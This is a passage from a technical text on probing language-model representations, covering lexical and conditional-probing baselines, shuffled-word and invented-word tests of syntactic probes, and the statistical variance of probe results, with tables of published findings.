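A random network can do well on part-of-speech tagging partly because the word vectors that enter its first layer already contain much of the information needed. Lexical baselines measure this contribution by predicting the probed property from the word alone. If a probe on a deeper layer does no better than a good lexical baseline, its score is no evidence that the encoder used context to determine the property.

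### Four lexical baselines

The simplest lexical baseline gives each word the label it has most often in the probe's training data. It works like a lookup table, so it cannot relate one word to another and has to guess the label of any word that isn't in that data.

Static embedding methods, such as GloVe and Word2Vec, give each word type one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large corpus. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. A probe that has learned from its labels that "dog" is a noun can therefore make a good guess at the part of speech of "hamster".

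The encoder's own input embeddings, often called layer 0, are the vectors the encoder looks up for each token before processing the sentence. They come from the same training run as the layers above them.

Some encoders compute a context-free encoding of each word instead of looking one up. ELMo computes it from the word's letters, so a probe can also detect an ending such as "-ed" on a word that was not in its training data.

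| Baseline | What it contains | What could explain a higher score on a deeper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | Label counts for each word in the probe's training data | Context, or similarities between words |
| Static word vectors | Each word's typical neighbours in a large corpus | Context, or better word vectors |
| Input embeddings | What the encoder learned about each token by itself | Context, including the other pieces of a split word |
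| Context-free word encodings | What the encoder learned about each word and its spelling | Context |

The order from weak to strong is only approximate, and it matters most when the probe has little training data. A predictor that sees only the word type v has to give every occurrence of v the same label. Its expected accuracy therefore cannot exceed

Σᵥ p(v) · maxₖ p(k | v),

where p(v) is the share of tokens that belong to type v, and p(k | v) is how often that type has label k. With unlimited data, the lookup table reaches this limit, and the other three baselines cannot pass it. With less data, the other three do better on rare and new words.

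Zhang and Bowman's results on CCG supertags show this effect. The table places the input embeddings of their largest language model between the per-word baseline and the model's best layer:

| Probe data | Most frequent tag | Input embeddings | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 68.3% | 70.7% | 90.1% |
| 100% | 71.6% | 72.0% | 93.1% |

The best layer's gain over the most frequent tag is almost the same in each row, between 21.5 and 21.8 points. Its gain over the input embeddings grows from 16.4 points with 1% of the data to 21.1 points with all of it. Similarities between words, rather than context, therefore account for about five points of the gain over the most frequent tag with 1% of the data, and almost none of it with all the data.

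### Names that the tokenizer splits

Current language models split rare words and names into several tokens, so the input embedding at one position covers only part of the word or name. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much this weakens the input-layer baseline while re-examining a 2024 claim that Llama-2 represents where places are and when historical figures lived. Linear probes read the activations at the last token of each name. The tokenizer of Pythia-2.8B, a second model in the study, split 97% of the names into more than one token.

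| Input to the probe | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embedding of the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of all input embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer chosen on validation data | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |

For year of death, the chosen layer scores 0.47 higher than the last token's embedding but only 0.26 higher than the average embedding of the name's tokens. Almost half of the apparent contribution of Llama's layers disappears when the baseline uses the whole name. For places, the choice of baseline matters much less.

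Barenholtz also tried stronger static vectors, each assigned to a Wikipedia article rather than to a word. For the people and places that have one, these vectors gave an R² of 0.80 for year of death, close to Llama's 0.82, and 0.79 for both coordinates, against Llama's 0.89 and 0.90. The result shows that fixed associations are enough to predict these properties once the right person or place is known. This baseline is given that information, but Llama's layers have to identify the person or place from the name, so the result does not show that they contribute nothing.

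### Where context helped in 2019

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) made the best-known early comparison with lexical baselines in *What do you learn from context?*, which covers four encoders: ELMo, BERT, the first GPT, and CoVe, an LSTM trained to translate. They marked one or two spans of text in each sentence and trained an MLP probe to label them. The probe received only the vectors inside those spans, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence came through the encoder.

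Each encoder had its own baseline. For CoVe this was GloVe, for ELMo the character-based layer, and for GPT and BERT their input embeddings. The scores for ELMo are F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. The last column shows how much of the baseline's distance from 100 the full encoder removes:

| Task | Lexical baseline | Full ELMo | Gain | Distance removed |
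|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 45% |
| Core roles (who did what to whom) | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 72% |
| Other roles (such as purpose or cause) | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 35% |
| Do two expressions refer to the same thing? | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
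| Properties of participants (such as awareness), second dataset | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Pronouns that require reasoning (Winograd) | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | none |
| Real-world relation between two things | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |

Context helped most with grammatical structure and with core roles, which depend closely on grammar. It helped little with the properties of participants and not at all with the Winograd pronouns. Tenney and colleagues inferred that these encoders capture syntax more than higher-level meaning. The gains in points understate how much context helps with parts of speech and named entities, because a probe can already identify most of them from the word alone.

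The contrast was already weaker for the largest encoder in the study. In judging whether two expressions refer to the same thing, BERT-large scored 91.4 against its baseline's 75.7, closing 65% of the gap to 100. It also improved on the baseline for Winograd pronouns, from 53.0 to 61.4, though with a margin of error of about six points.

The choice of baseline can change a gain as much as the choice of encoder. GloVe scored 56.1 on phrase types, 13 points below ELMo's character-based layer. ELMo's gain was 15.4 points over that layer and would have been 28.5 over GloVe, with the additional points coming from better word vectors.

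A gain over a lexical baseline also does not show that training taught the encoder to use context. Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the character-based layer with random ones, and the model still clearly beat the baseline. Training accounted for a little over 70% of full ELMo's improvement over the baseline.

### Why subtracting scores can mislead

Each of these gains is a difference between two scores, and it can hide what a representation contributes if the baseline and the probe on the representation label different words correctly.

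Suppose a baseline uses only each word's usual tag, and a representation encodes only what the context implies about the tag. For some tokens, the context implies nothing about the tag.

| Share of tokens | Usual tag | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%: usual use, clear context | right | right | right |
| 10%: unusual use, clear context | wrong | right | right |
| 10%: usual use, uninformative context | right | no answer | right |
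| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The representation adds information even though the two scores are equal. A probe that receives both the word and its context can follow the context where it is clear and use the word's usual tag elsewhere. Even a linear probe can do this by giving the context more weight.

The probe needs some sign of which input to rely on. If the representation strongly indicated wrong answers in the last 10% of cases, and nothing distinguished them from its correct ones, the probe could not exceed 90%. A difference of zero is therefore consistent with a real contribution of 0 to 10 points.

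Subtracting the baseline score can make a useful representation look worse than the baseline. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) describe a representation that encodes the part of speech only where the word does not determine it. Since few words are ambiguous, a probe on this representation alone would score below the lexical baseline, although the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. They point out that the gain Pimentel and colleagues compute with control functions is also a subtraction in practice.

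### Conditional probing

Conditional probing compares two probes that both receive the baseline as input. Let B be a token's baseline vector and R the token's representation. The researcher trains one probe on the combined vector [B; R] and another on [B; 0], where zeros replace R, then subtracts the second score from the first. R is no longer penalized for lacking information that B contains, or credited for repeating it.

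Hewitt and colleagues define the quantity that this procedure estimates in terms of usable information, a theory that Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Choose a family V of probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about a property Y, given R, is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | R)].

The usable information that R adds to B is the reduction in this uncertainty when the probe receives R as well:

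I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

Ordinary mutual information would not work here, because an encoder cannot increase it. An encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a linear probe cannot extract it. Decryption makes that information usable, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that encoders do something similar when they make a property easier to predict.

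Subtraction estimates H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R) instead. The conditional value is larger by

H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R),

which is what the baseline adds to the representation. This cannot be negative if the probes in V are able to ignore B, as linear probes can by giving it zero weight. The two methods agree when the representation has kept everything useful in the baseline. That is nearly the case for the place names and death years, where Barenholtz found that adding static word vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01.

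### Parts of speech in the deeper layers

Hewitt and Liang left open whether ELMo's first recurrent layer represents parts of speech better than the second does or only makes the word easier to identify.

Conditioning on the character-based layer removes the advantage of knowing the word. Subtracting that baseline gives 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech for the first recurrent layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning on it gives 0.22 and 0.20. Conditioning halves the first layer's lead, so word identity seems to explain part of it.

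The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer similar to BERT. Hewitt and colleagues used its input embeddings as the baseline and trained linear probes for 17 parts of speech and for grammatical relations. The table gives the gains in bits, calculated from their log losses:

| Layer | POS: subtraction | POS: conditioning | Relations: subtraction | Relations: conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
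| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

From layer 4 to layer 12, the part-of-speech gain falls by 20% with subtraction but only 3% with conditioning. The part-of-speech information that fades in the later layers, as earlier work had suggested, was mostly already in the input embeddings. The part that RoBERTa derives from context remains accessible almost to the end. Conditioning also reduces the decline for grammatical relations, but doesn't eliminate it. It doesn't change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

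The correction changes accuracy only slightly. A probe on layer 12 alone labels 96.9% of words correctly, and adding the input embeddings raises this to 97.5%. For sentiment at layer 4, adding the embeddings slightly worsens the log loss, from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. Extra inputs should not worsen the loss if training finds the best probe and the test set is large enough, so differences of this size are probably noise.

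### A smaller gain on other data

Conditional gains are easiest to compare between layers that process the same data. On different data, the gain can shrink because the input contains less information about the property being probed.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) demonstrates this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. The probe predicts how precise the combined estimate is. That precision depends on the studies' reported error margins, which serve as the baseline, and on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the transformer has to infer from the results. When the studies became noisier, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, as if the representation had become half as good.

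But the lead of a linear predictor with access to the full input over the baseline, which Garg calls the headroom, also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation provided about 95% of the headroom in both cases, so the drop came from less informative data rather than a worse representation. Correcting for headroom requires an estimate of what the full input can predict, which is easy to get in a simulation but hard to get for most properties of natural language.

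### Information that appears only in combination

Conditioning on the baseline can also credit a representation with information that neither contains alone. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a way to divide the information that two sources give about a target. Information is unique if only one source contains it, redundant if both do, and synergistic if it emerges only when both are present. Conditioning on the baseline removes the redundant part but keeps the representation's unique part and the synergistic part.

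For example, a representation might contain a single number that is 1 when a word has its less common part of speech and 0 otherwise. The number alone is little help in predicting whether the word is a noun or a verb, but the number and the word together determine the answer. "Dog" is usually a noun and "walk" is usually a verb, so a 1 means that "dog" is a verb or that "walk" is a noun.

Whether the representation gets credit for this depends on the probe. A linear probe adds a fixed amount to the score for "noun" whenever the number is 1. That amount would have to be negative for "dog" and positive for "walk", so no single value works for both. An MLP can learn a different adjustment for each word. An MLP probe may therefore show a large conditional gain for a representation that has no usable part-of-speech information on its own.

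### When the baseline leaves out a cue

Conditioning on a baseline removes only the information that the baseline contains. If the baseline misses a simple cue in the text, the representation still gets credit for it, however carefully the researcher combines the baseline and the representation.

For example, in the last task in the comparison of ELMo with its lexical layer, where context brought the largest gain, the probe has to identify the relation between two marked words, such as "burst" and "pressure" in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure". The word "caused" nearly determines the answer, but the lexical baseline sees only the two marked words. Conditioning on the vectors for "burst" and "pressure" would not help, because they contain no information about "caused" either. Full ELMo was a weighted mixture of layers that included the lexical one, so its 22-point gain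 was already close to a conditional gain.

Tenney and colleagues suspected that the words in a sentence could reveal the relation, so they added a list of those words, without their order, to the baseline. This captured more than 70% of ELMo's gain on relation classification. Most of what had looked like an understanding of relations therefore required only knowing which words were present. On most other tasks, the word list captured much less of the gain.

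Another baseline included each word's immediate neighbours. One neighbour on each side closed 72% of the average gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and two closed 79%. For labelling phrase types, two neighbours on each side were enough to match ELMo. The remaining gap was larger for identifying expressions that refer to the same thing, which are often far apart. For similar reasons, studies of language model agents use baselines built from position and text.

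Garg shows how far a missing cue can change the result, with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A player who places a disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's own. Researchers have trained probes to read the resulting board from the activations, in order to test whether the transformer tracks the game. Garg's richest baseline records which player placed each disc but never flips one. With linear probes throughout, the accuracies per square were:

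| Labels | Baseline | Representation | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8% | 74.5% | 76.7% | −0.1 points |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 18.0 points |

When the labels mark discs as black or white, a linear probe on the representation does no better than the baseline. Its 74.5% accuracy would have looked like evidence that the transformer computes the board if the baseline had been a cruder summary of the moves, which reached only 62%. When the labels instead mark whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, the representation closes almost all of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The transformer does track the flips, in a form that a linear probe can read when discs are labeled relative to the current player.

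A nonlinear probe reached 89% on the black-and-white labels. This closes 72% of the gap between the crude baseline and a perfect score, but only 45% of the gap between the richer baseline and a perfect score. Garg therefore recommends reporting a series of baselines, each of which contains the previous one. The series has to stop before the computation under study, because a baseline that also flipped the discs would reproduce the board exactly and no encoder could improve on it.

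## Shuffled word order as a test of syntactic probes

A lexical baseline predicts from a word without the rest of its sentence. Researchers can also keep all the words and remove only their order. In English, word order shows who does what to whom, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have different subjects even though they contain the same words. If a probe for syntax scores about as high without word order as with it, the score is weak evidence that the encoder represents syntax.

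### Three ways to separate words from syntax

Researchers can shuffle the words they feed to a normally trained encoder, or pretrain a new encoder on shuffled text. They can also keep the order and replace the content words with invented ones, as in "the dov glimmed the trake".

| Manipulation | What it removes | What it leaves | What a high probe score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled input | The order of this sentence | The words, and all that the encoder learned in training | The words alone predict the label, or the encoder has inferred a likely order |
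| Shuffled pretraining | Most of what the encoder could learn about order | Which words occur together, and the normal order of the sentences used for probing | Word co-occurrence or the probe's own training is enough |
| Invented words | Word meanings and typical companions | Order, function words such as "the", and endings such as "-ed" | The probe can find the structure without word meanings |

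All three can also lower a score for a reason unrelated to syntax, because the encoder or the probe receives input unlike its training data.

A high score on shuffled input is ambiguous too, because the words of a sentence are often enough to work out their order. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), shuffling the input hurt models on nearly all tasks in GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests. The loss was small or absent when a language model first searched for the most likely order of the shuffled words. But in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), language models asked to restore scrambled expressions often recovered the meaning without recovering the exact order.

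### RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia text. They first shuffled the words within each sentence at random so that no word stayed in its original position. In milder variants, they kept sequences of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled the sequences.

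For comparison, they trained one encoder on normal text and another on words drawn at random according to their frequency. The random text preserves how common each word is but not which words occur together. They also trained an encoder on normal text but removed its position embeddings, the vectors that represent each token's position in RoBERTa. Without them, the encoder cannot distinguish one word order from another.

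All the encoders then received normal sentences. After fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further on a task, the encoder pretrained on shuffled words was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than the normal one, compared with 18 points for the encoder pretrained on random words.

The syntactic probes had to find the word on which each word depends. Sinha and colleagues tried 50 random probe configurations for each encoder, on the Penn Treebank and on the smaller English Web Treebank. The table gives the percentage of words for which the best probe found the right answer:

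| Pretraining text | Penn, MLP | Penn, linear | Web, MLP | Web, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.0 | 66.5 | 80.4 | 66.3 |
| Shuffled four-word sequences | 85.6 | 66.5 | 78.0 | 65.6 |
| Shuffled two-word sequences | 84.7 | 64.7 | 78.2 | 65.0 |
| Shuffled words | 79.4 | 57.2 | 69.3 | 56.2 |
| Random words | 80.1 | 57.3 | 74.2 | 65.7 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that word co-occurrence largely explains the success of this kind of pretraining, and that such probes may be poor tests of syntax. The table supports their second conclusion better than their first. The encoder trained on random words, which contain no co-occurrence patterns, scored at least as high as the one trained on shuffled sentences, so co-occurrence cannot explain the shuffled encoder's probe scores.

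A likelier explanation is that the probes learned much of the parsing from their own training sentences, which were in normal order. When the researchers replaced the probe with a full parser, the differences nearly vanished. On the Penn Treebank, it scored 95.4% with the normal encoder, 95.9% with the shuffled one and 95.8% with the one trained on random words. The researchers used an untrained encoder only in the fine-tuning tests and did not probe it, so it is unclear how much even the training on random words contributed.

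Probes for properties of whole sentences separated the encoders more clearly:

| Property | Normal | Shuffled words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8% | 87.9% | 68.5% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 78.3% | 70.9% | 61.5% |
| Two adjacent words swapped? | 81.8% | 58.4% | 57.4% |

For tense, co-occurrence does seem to be enough. For detecting swapped words, pretraining on shuffled sentences was barely better than pretraining on random words.

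Sinha and colleagues also tested grammar without training a probe. They hid a verb and checked whether the encoder gave the correct singular or plural form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Wikipedia sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, the normal encoder was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%. On a set of constructed sentence pairs, the scores were 88.1% and 70.7%. On a third dataset, in which random words replaced the originals, the two encoders scored almost the same, but the results varied widely between training runs.

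### How order survives the shuffle

The results on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, seemed paradoxical. After fine-tuning, the encoder trained on shuffled text reached 89.7%, while the encoder trained on normal text without position embeddings reached only 57.2%. If the shuffled text contained no information about order, it is unclear what position embeddings could have learned from it.

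Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that some order survived the shuffling. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split rare words into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. The encoder could learn from these pieces that a token's neighbours help to predict it.

Some neighbouring words also stay together by chance. In an unrestricted shuffle of n words, two neighbours stay adjacent and in order with probability 1/n, because (n − 1)! of the n! arrangements keep the pair intact. The probability is 20% for a five-word sentence and 4% for a 25-word sentence.

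Sentence length has a subtler effect. Even in a perfectly random order, a token's position gives some information about which word it is likely to be, because only long sentences have a 30th position and some words, such as "thank", are more common in short ones.

Ravishankar and colleagues tested these explanations on much smaller versions of RoBERTa, trained on 100,000 sentences. Shuffling after tokenization removed only part of the regular structure in the position embeddings. The structure disappeared when they drew tokens at random from the whole corpus, which broke the link between words and sentence length. Some structure returned when they drew tokens from different distributions for short and long sentences.

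They also trained linear probes on the full-size encoders to recover word order from normal sentences. A probe had to decide which of two words came first, or to predict a word's position:

| Encoder | Which word is first? | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Shuffled words | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 50.2% | 0.03 |

These scores are weaker evidence than the position embeddings. The probed sentences were in normal order and the encoder received each token's position as input, so it only had to preserve that information. An untrained encoder with position embeddings might also do this, but the comparison did not include one.

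### Tasks that need word order

On harder tasks, Ravishankar and colleagues found larger losses from shuffled pretraining than Sinha and colleagues had. They fine-tuned the same full-size encoders on tasks from SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun problems:

| Task | Normal | Shuffled words | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
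| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Pronouns (Winograd) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is. Sid and Mark are equally plausible in either role, so only the word order shows who explained. On the Winograd problems, the shuffled encoder did no better than the one without position embeddings.

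These encoders were trained on the original shuffled text, which retained traces of word order. The small encoders trained on more thoroughly shuffled text were unsuitable for fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much further scores would fall without those traces.

### Which premises hold

Sinha and colleagues' argument assumes that shuffling removed the information about word order, which is not strictly true. Their shuffling may also have left another pattern, because they used the same seed for every sentence. Sentences of equal length could therefore be reordered in the same way, which an encoder might learn to undo. They noticed this and trained another encoder with varied seeds. It scored similarly on most tasks after fine-tuning, but they did not repeat the probes.

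However, the surviving order does not seem enough to explain the fine-tuning results. The corpus of random words also kept the pieces of each word together, yet the encoder trained on it reached only 58.6% on PAWS, far below the shuffled encoder. The shuffled sentences must have provided something more, either co-occurrence or the neighbours that stayed together by chance. Shuffling words across blocks of up to 512 tokens gave results in between, but it weakened both, so it cannot show which one mattered.

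The argument also assumes that an encoder without syntax would do badly after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can teach an encoder about word order. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well, the shuffled encoder's accuracy on normal PAWS sentences fell from 89.7% to 73.3%. Its good result had depended on seeing normal word order during fine-tuning.

The SuperGLUE results show that only some tasks need word order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested the same encoders on word analogies. Shuffling words within sentences changed the scores only slightly and sometimes improved them. According to the paper, the competing explanations have not yet been widely validated.

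The warning about probes holds even if the shuffling was imperfect. With an MLP probe on the Penn Treebank, the encoder trained on shuffled words scored within eight points of the normal one, but it was 32 points behind at choosing verb forms in the Wikipedia sentences. An encoder can therefore score high on this kind of probe even if it handles grammar poorly. The broader claim that pretraining succeeds mostly without syntax is less certain, because it rests on tasks that often do not require syntax.

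The shuffled encoder could also have learned some real syntax from the leaks. Ravishankar and colleagues trained Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe on the encoders and sorted the dependencies by length. The shuffled encoder came closest to the normal one on dependencies between adjacent words, where an encoder that had learned a little about neighbouring words should do best.

### When word order and word meaning conflict

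Most sentences are poor tests of word order because the words alone suggest the structure. A reader who sees "chef", "onion" and "chopped" in any order will assume that the chef did the chopping. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) therefore examines sentences where word order conflicts with the roles that the words suggest.

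They trained an MLP probe with 64 hidden units at each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind. They also trained a probe on the encoders' word vectors, without context or position. They counted a noun as non-prototypical if this word-only probe assigned it the wrong role. An inanimate subject is a typical example.

The probes were accurate at every layer for prototypical nouns but became accurate only after the middle layers for non-prototypical ones. Because most nouns are prototypical, average accuracy was high throughout and hid this change.

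The selection itself can produce a small improvement. The word-only probe is by definition wrong about every non-prototypical noun, so a probe that merely made different mistakes would do better on them, but it would not reach high accuracy.

Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped subjects and objects to create sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef". The sentences in each pair contained the same words, so a probe could not label both correctly from the words alone. In the higher layers, the probes trained on ordinary sentences classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy.

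A probe might still do this by using the fact that subjects tend to come early in a sentence. To test this, they trained and tested probes on sentences whose words had moved by at most two places, which kept early words near the start. Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns fell close to chance, while accuracy on prototypical ones stayed steady. Rough position is therefore not enough, and both encoders represent grammatical role in a way that depends on exact word order.

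### Syntax with invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, kept the word order but removed the meanings. They replaced words in the test set of the English Web Treebank with pronounceable invented words, with regular endings that match the grammar of the originals. They call these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The grammatical trees stay the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should score the same on both versions.

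They trained two probes on 9,444 normal sentences. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe learns a matrix B such that the squared distance

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of links between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their representations. The perceptron probe uses the same kind of distance, but its training directly rewards correct trees. To turn distances into a tree, both probes connect all the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance.

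Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the perceptron probe by the percentage of correct links. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined static word vectors with position embeddings.

The structural probe's score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. One baseline predicts the most common tree for a sentence of a given length, regardless of its words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

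The probes rely on more than syntax, but the drop does not show how much syntax the encoders represent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about this because their probes were not trained on invented words. The researchers had too few of these words to build a training set.

The way they handled split words may also explain part of GPT-2's poor result. When a tokenizer divided a word into pieces, they used only the vector of the first piece. Tokenizers are likely to split invented words, and GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first piece contains no information about an ending such as "-ed" in a later piece. BERT and RoBERTa process text in both directions and do not have this problem.

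*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) ran a related test using interventions instead of probes. It compared sentences that follow ordinary grammar with sentences that follow artificial rules based on word position. The models did better on the ordinary grammar even with invented words, though by a smaller margin than with English words. Many of the same neurons affected performance with both vocabularies, so at least part of the mechanism does not depend on familiar words.

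### Shuffling tests on newer models

Newer work supports the warning that syntactic probes rely on simple cues. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes tended to link words that stand close together. In simple sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy by about 40 points. A word's predictability from its context made little difference. This suggests that unlikely combinations of real words would lower the probes' accuracy less than long-distance links would, although invented words may still be harder.

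It is less clear how the original shuffled RoBERTa would compare on this probe. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that a structural probe recovered at most 9.3% of the links from the shuffled model, compared with 81.5% from BERT. They conclude that the shuffled model does not represent grammatical trees at any layer.

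That score is about what random trees would get. A tree over n words contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so a random tree includes any given link with probability 2/n, or 8% for a sentence of 24 words. Yet Ravishankar and colleagues predicted word positions from the same encoder with an R² of 0.60. A probe that can read positions should at least link neighbouring words, which would give a much higher score, so the result may come from a problem with the probe or its training. Probing a normally trained RoBERTa in the same way would help to check this, but none of the study's five other models was one.

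Later experiments with shuffled training text mostly measure how well a model learns to predict it. They distinguish a fixed rule, which reorders all sentences of the same length in the same way, from a new random order for every sentence. *Anything Goes?* (2025) points out that a fixed reordering can be reversed exactly. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on nine languages and on altered versions of them, including fixed shuffles. In most cases, it learned the altered versions about as easily as the originals, contrary to a 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues that found a preference for normal English.

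Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared the two kinds of shuffle across model sizes. The table shows how much higher perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was on shuffled text than on normal text:

| Model | Fixed shuffle | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +58% | +84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +39% | +88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +37% | +92% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +22% | +34% |
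| Qwen2.5 14B | +17% | +39% |

Larger models within each family did better than smaller ones on the fixed shuffle but not on the random one. Part of the gap for random shuffles is unavoidable, since no model can predict an order that follows no rule. The larger models had also learned English word order from normal text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on shuffled text.

None of these experiments applies syntactic probes to a large model trained only on shuffled text, so Sinha and colleagues' probe scores are still evidence only about a 125-million-parameter encoder from 2021. A larger model may be better at exploiting a repeated reordering, so repeating their experiment at that scale would require a stricter shuffle, with each sentence given its own random order after the tokenizer has split the words.

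Probing studies of newer models have also used shuffled input as a control. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) sorted the neurons of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B by whether they were active on normal text, on shuffled text or on both. Probes for the grammatical characteristics of languages scored about the same on all three groups. Many such characteristics are constant within a language, so a probe may be able to predict them by recognising the language from its words, which shuffling leaves intact. The similar scores therefore do not necessarily show that the models represent grammar independently of word order.

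## How much probe results vary between runs

Some gaps in the earlier comparisons are very small. For example, Hewitt and Liang's MLP beat their linear probe on part-of-speech tagging by only 0.1 points. A gap of that size might disappear or change sign with a new random seed or new test sentences. How much a result could vary depends on which parts of the experiment change between runs, and which parts should change depends on the claim the result is used to support.

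### What can change between runs

| Source of variation | What to repeat | Claims it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's seed | Train the probe again on the same vectors | Any claim based on one trained probe |
| Encoder's pretraining seed | Pretrain the encoder again | Claims about an architecture, a training text or a training method |
| Sample of labelled data | Draw new sentences, or resample the existing ones | Any claim that goes beyond these sentences |
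| Train-test split | Divide the same data differently | Any claim based on a single split |
| Draw of random control labels | Draw the labels again and retrain the control probe | Claims about selectivity |
| Choice of the best layer or setting | Choose on some data and score on other data | Claims about the highest score, or about where in the network a property appears |

Testing a claim about one checkpoint (one particular set of trained weights) doesn't require models trained from other pretraining seeds. If a probe detects tense in the released BERT, that finding holds even if BERTs trained from other seeds lack it. Testing the claim that predicting hidden words teaches an encoder about tense does require other seeds, because that claim is about a training method and the released BERT is only one result of it.

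Most of these sources can move a score up or down. Choosing the best layer on the test data tends to push it up.

### When a two-point gap is unresolved

Suppose a probe is right on 80% of 1,000 independent test items. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points. If a second probe scores 82% on a different set of 1,000 items, the variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. Two equally good probes would differ by two points or more about a quarter of the time, so the gap is unresolved.

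Testing both probes on the same items usually helps, because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Only the items that exactly one probe gets right can then affect the difference. If the first probe alone is right on a share a of the items, and the second alone on a share b, the standard error of the difference is

√((a + b − (b − a)²)/n).

McNemar's test uses the same items. It divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The table applies both formulas to the two-point gap. Its last column gives the number of shared items needed to detect a true gap of this size 80% of the time.

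| Items that only one probe gets right | Standard error | McNemar statistic | p | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
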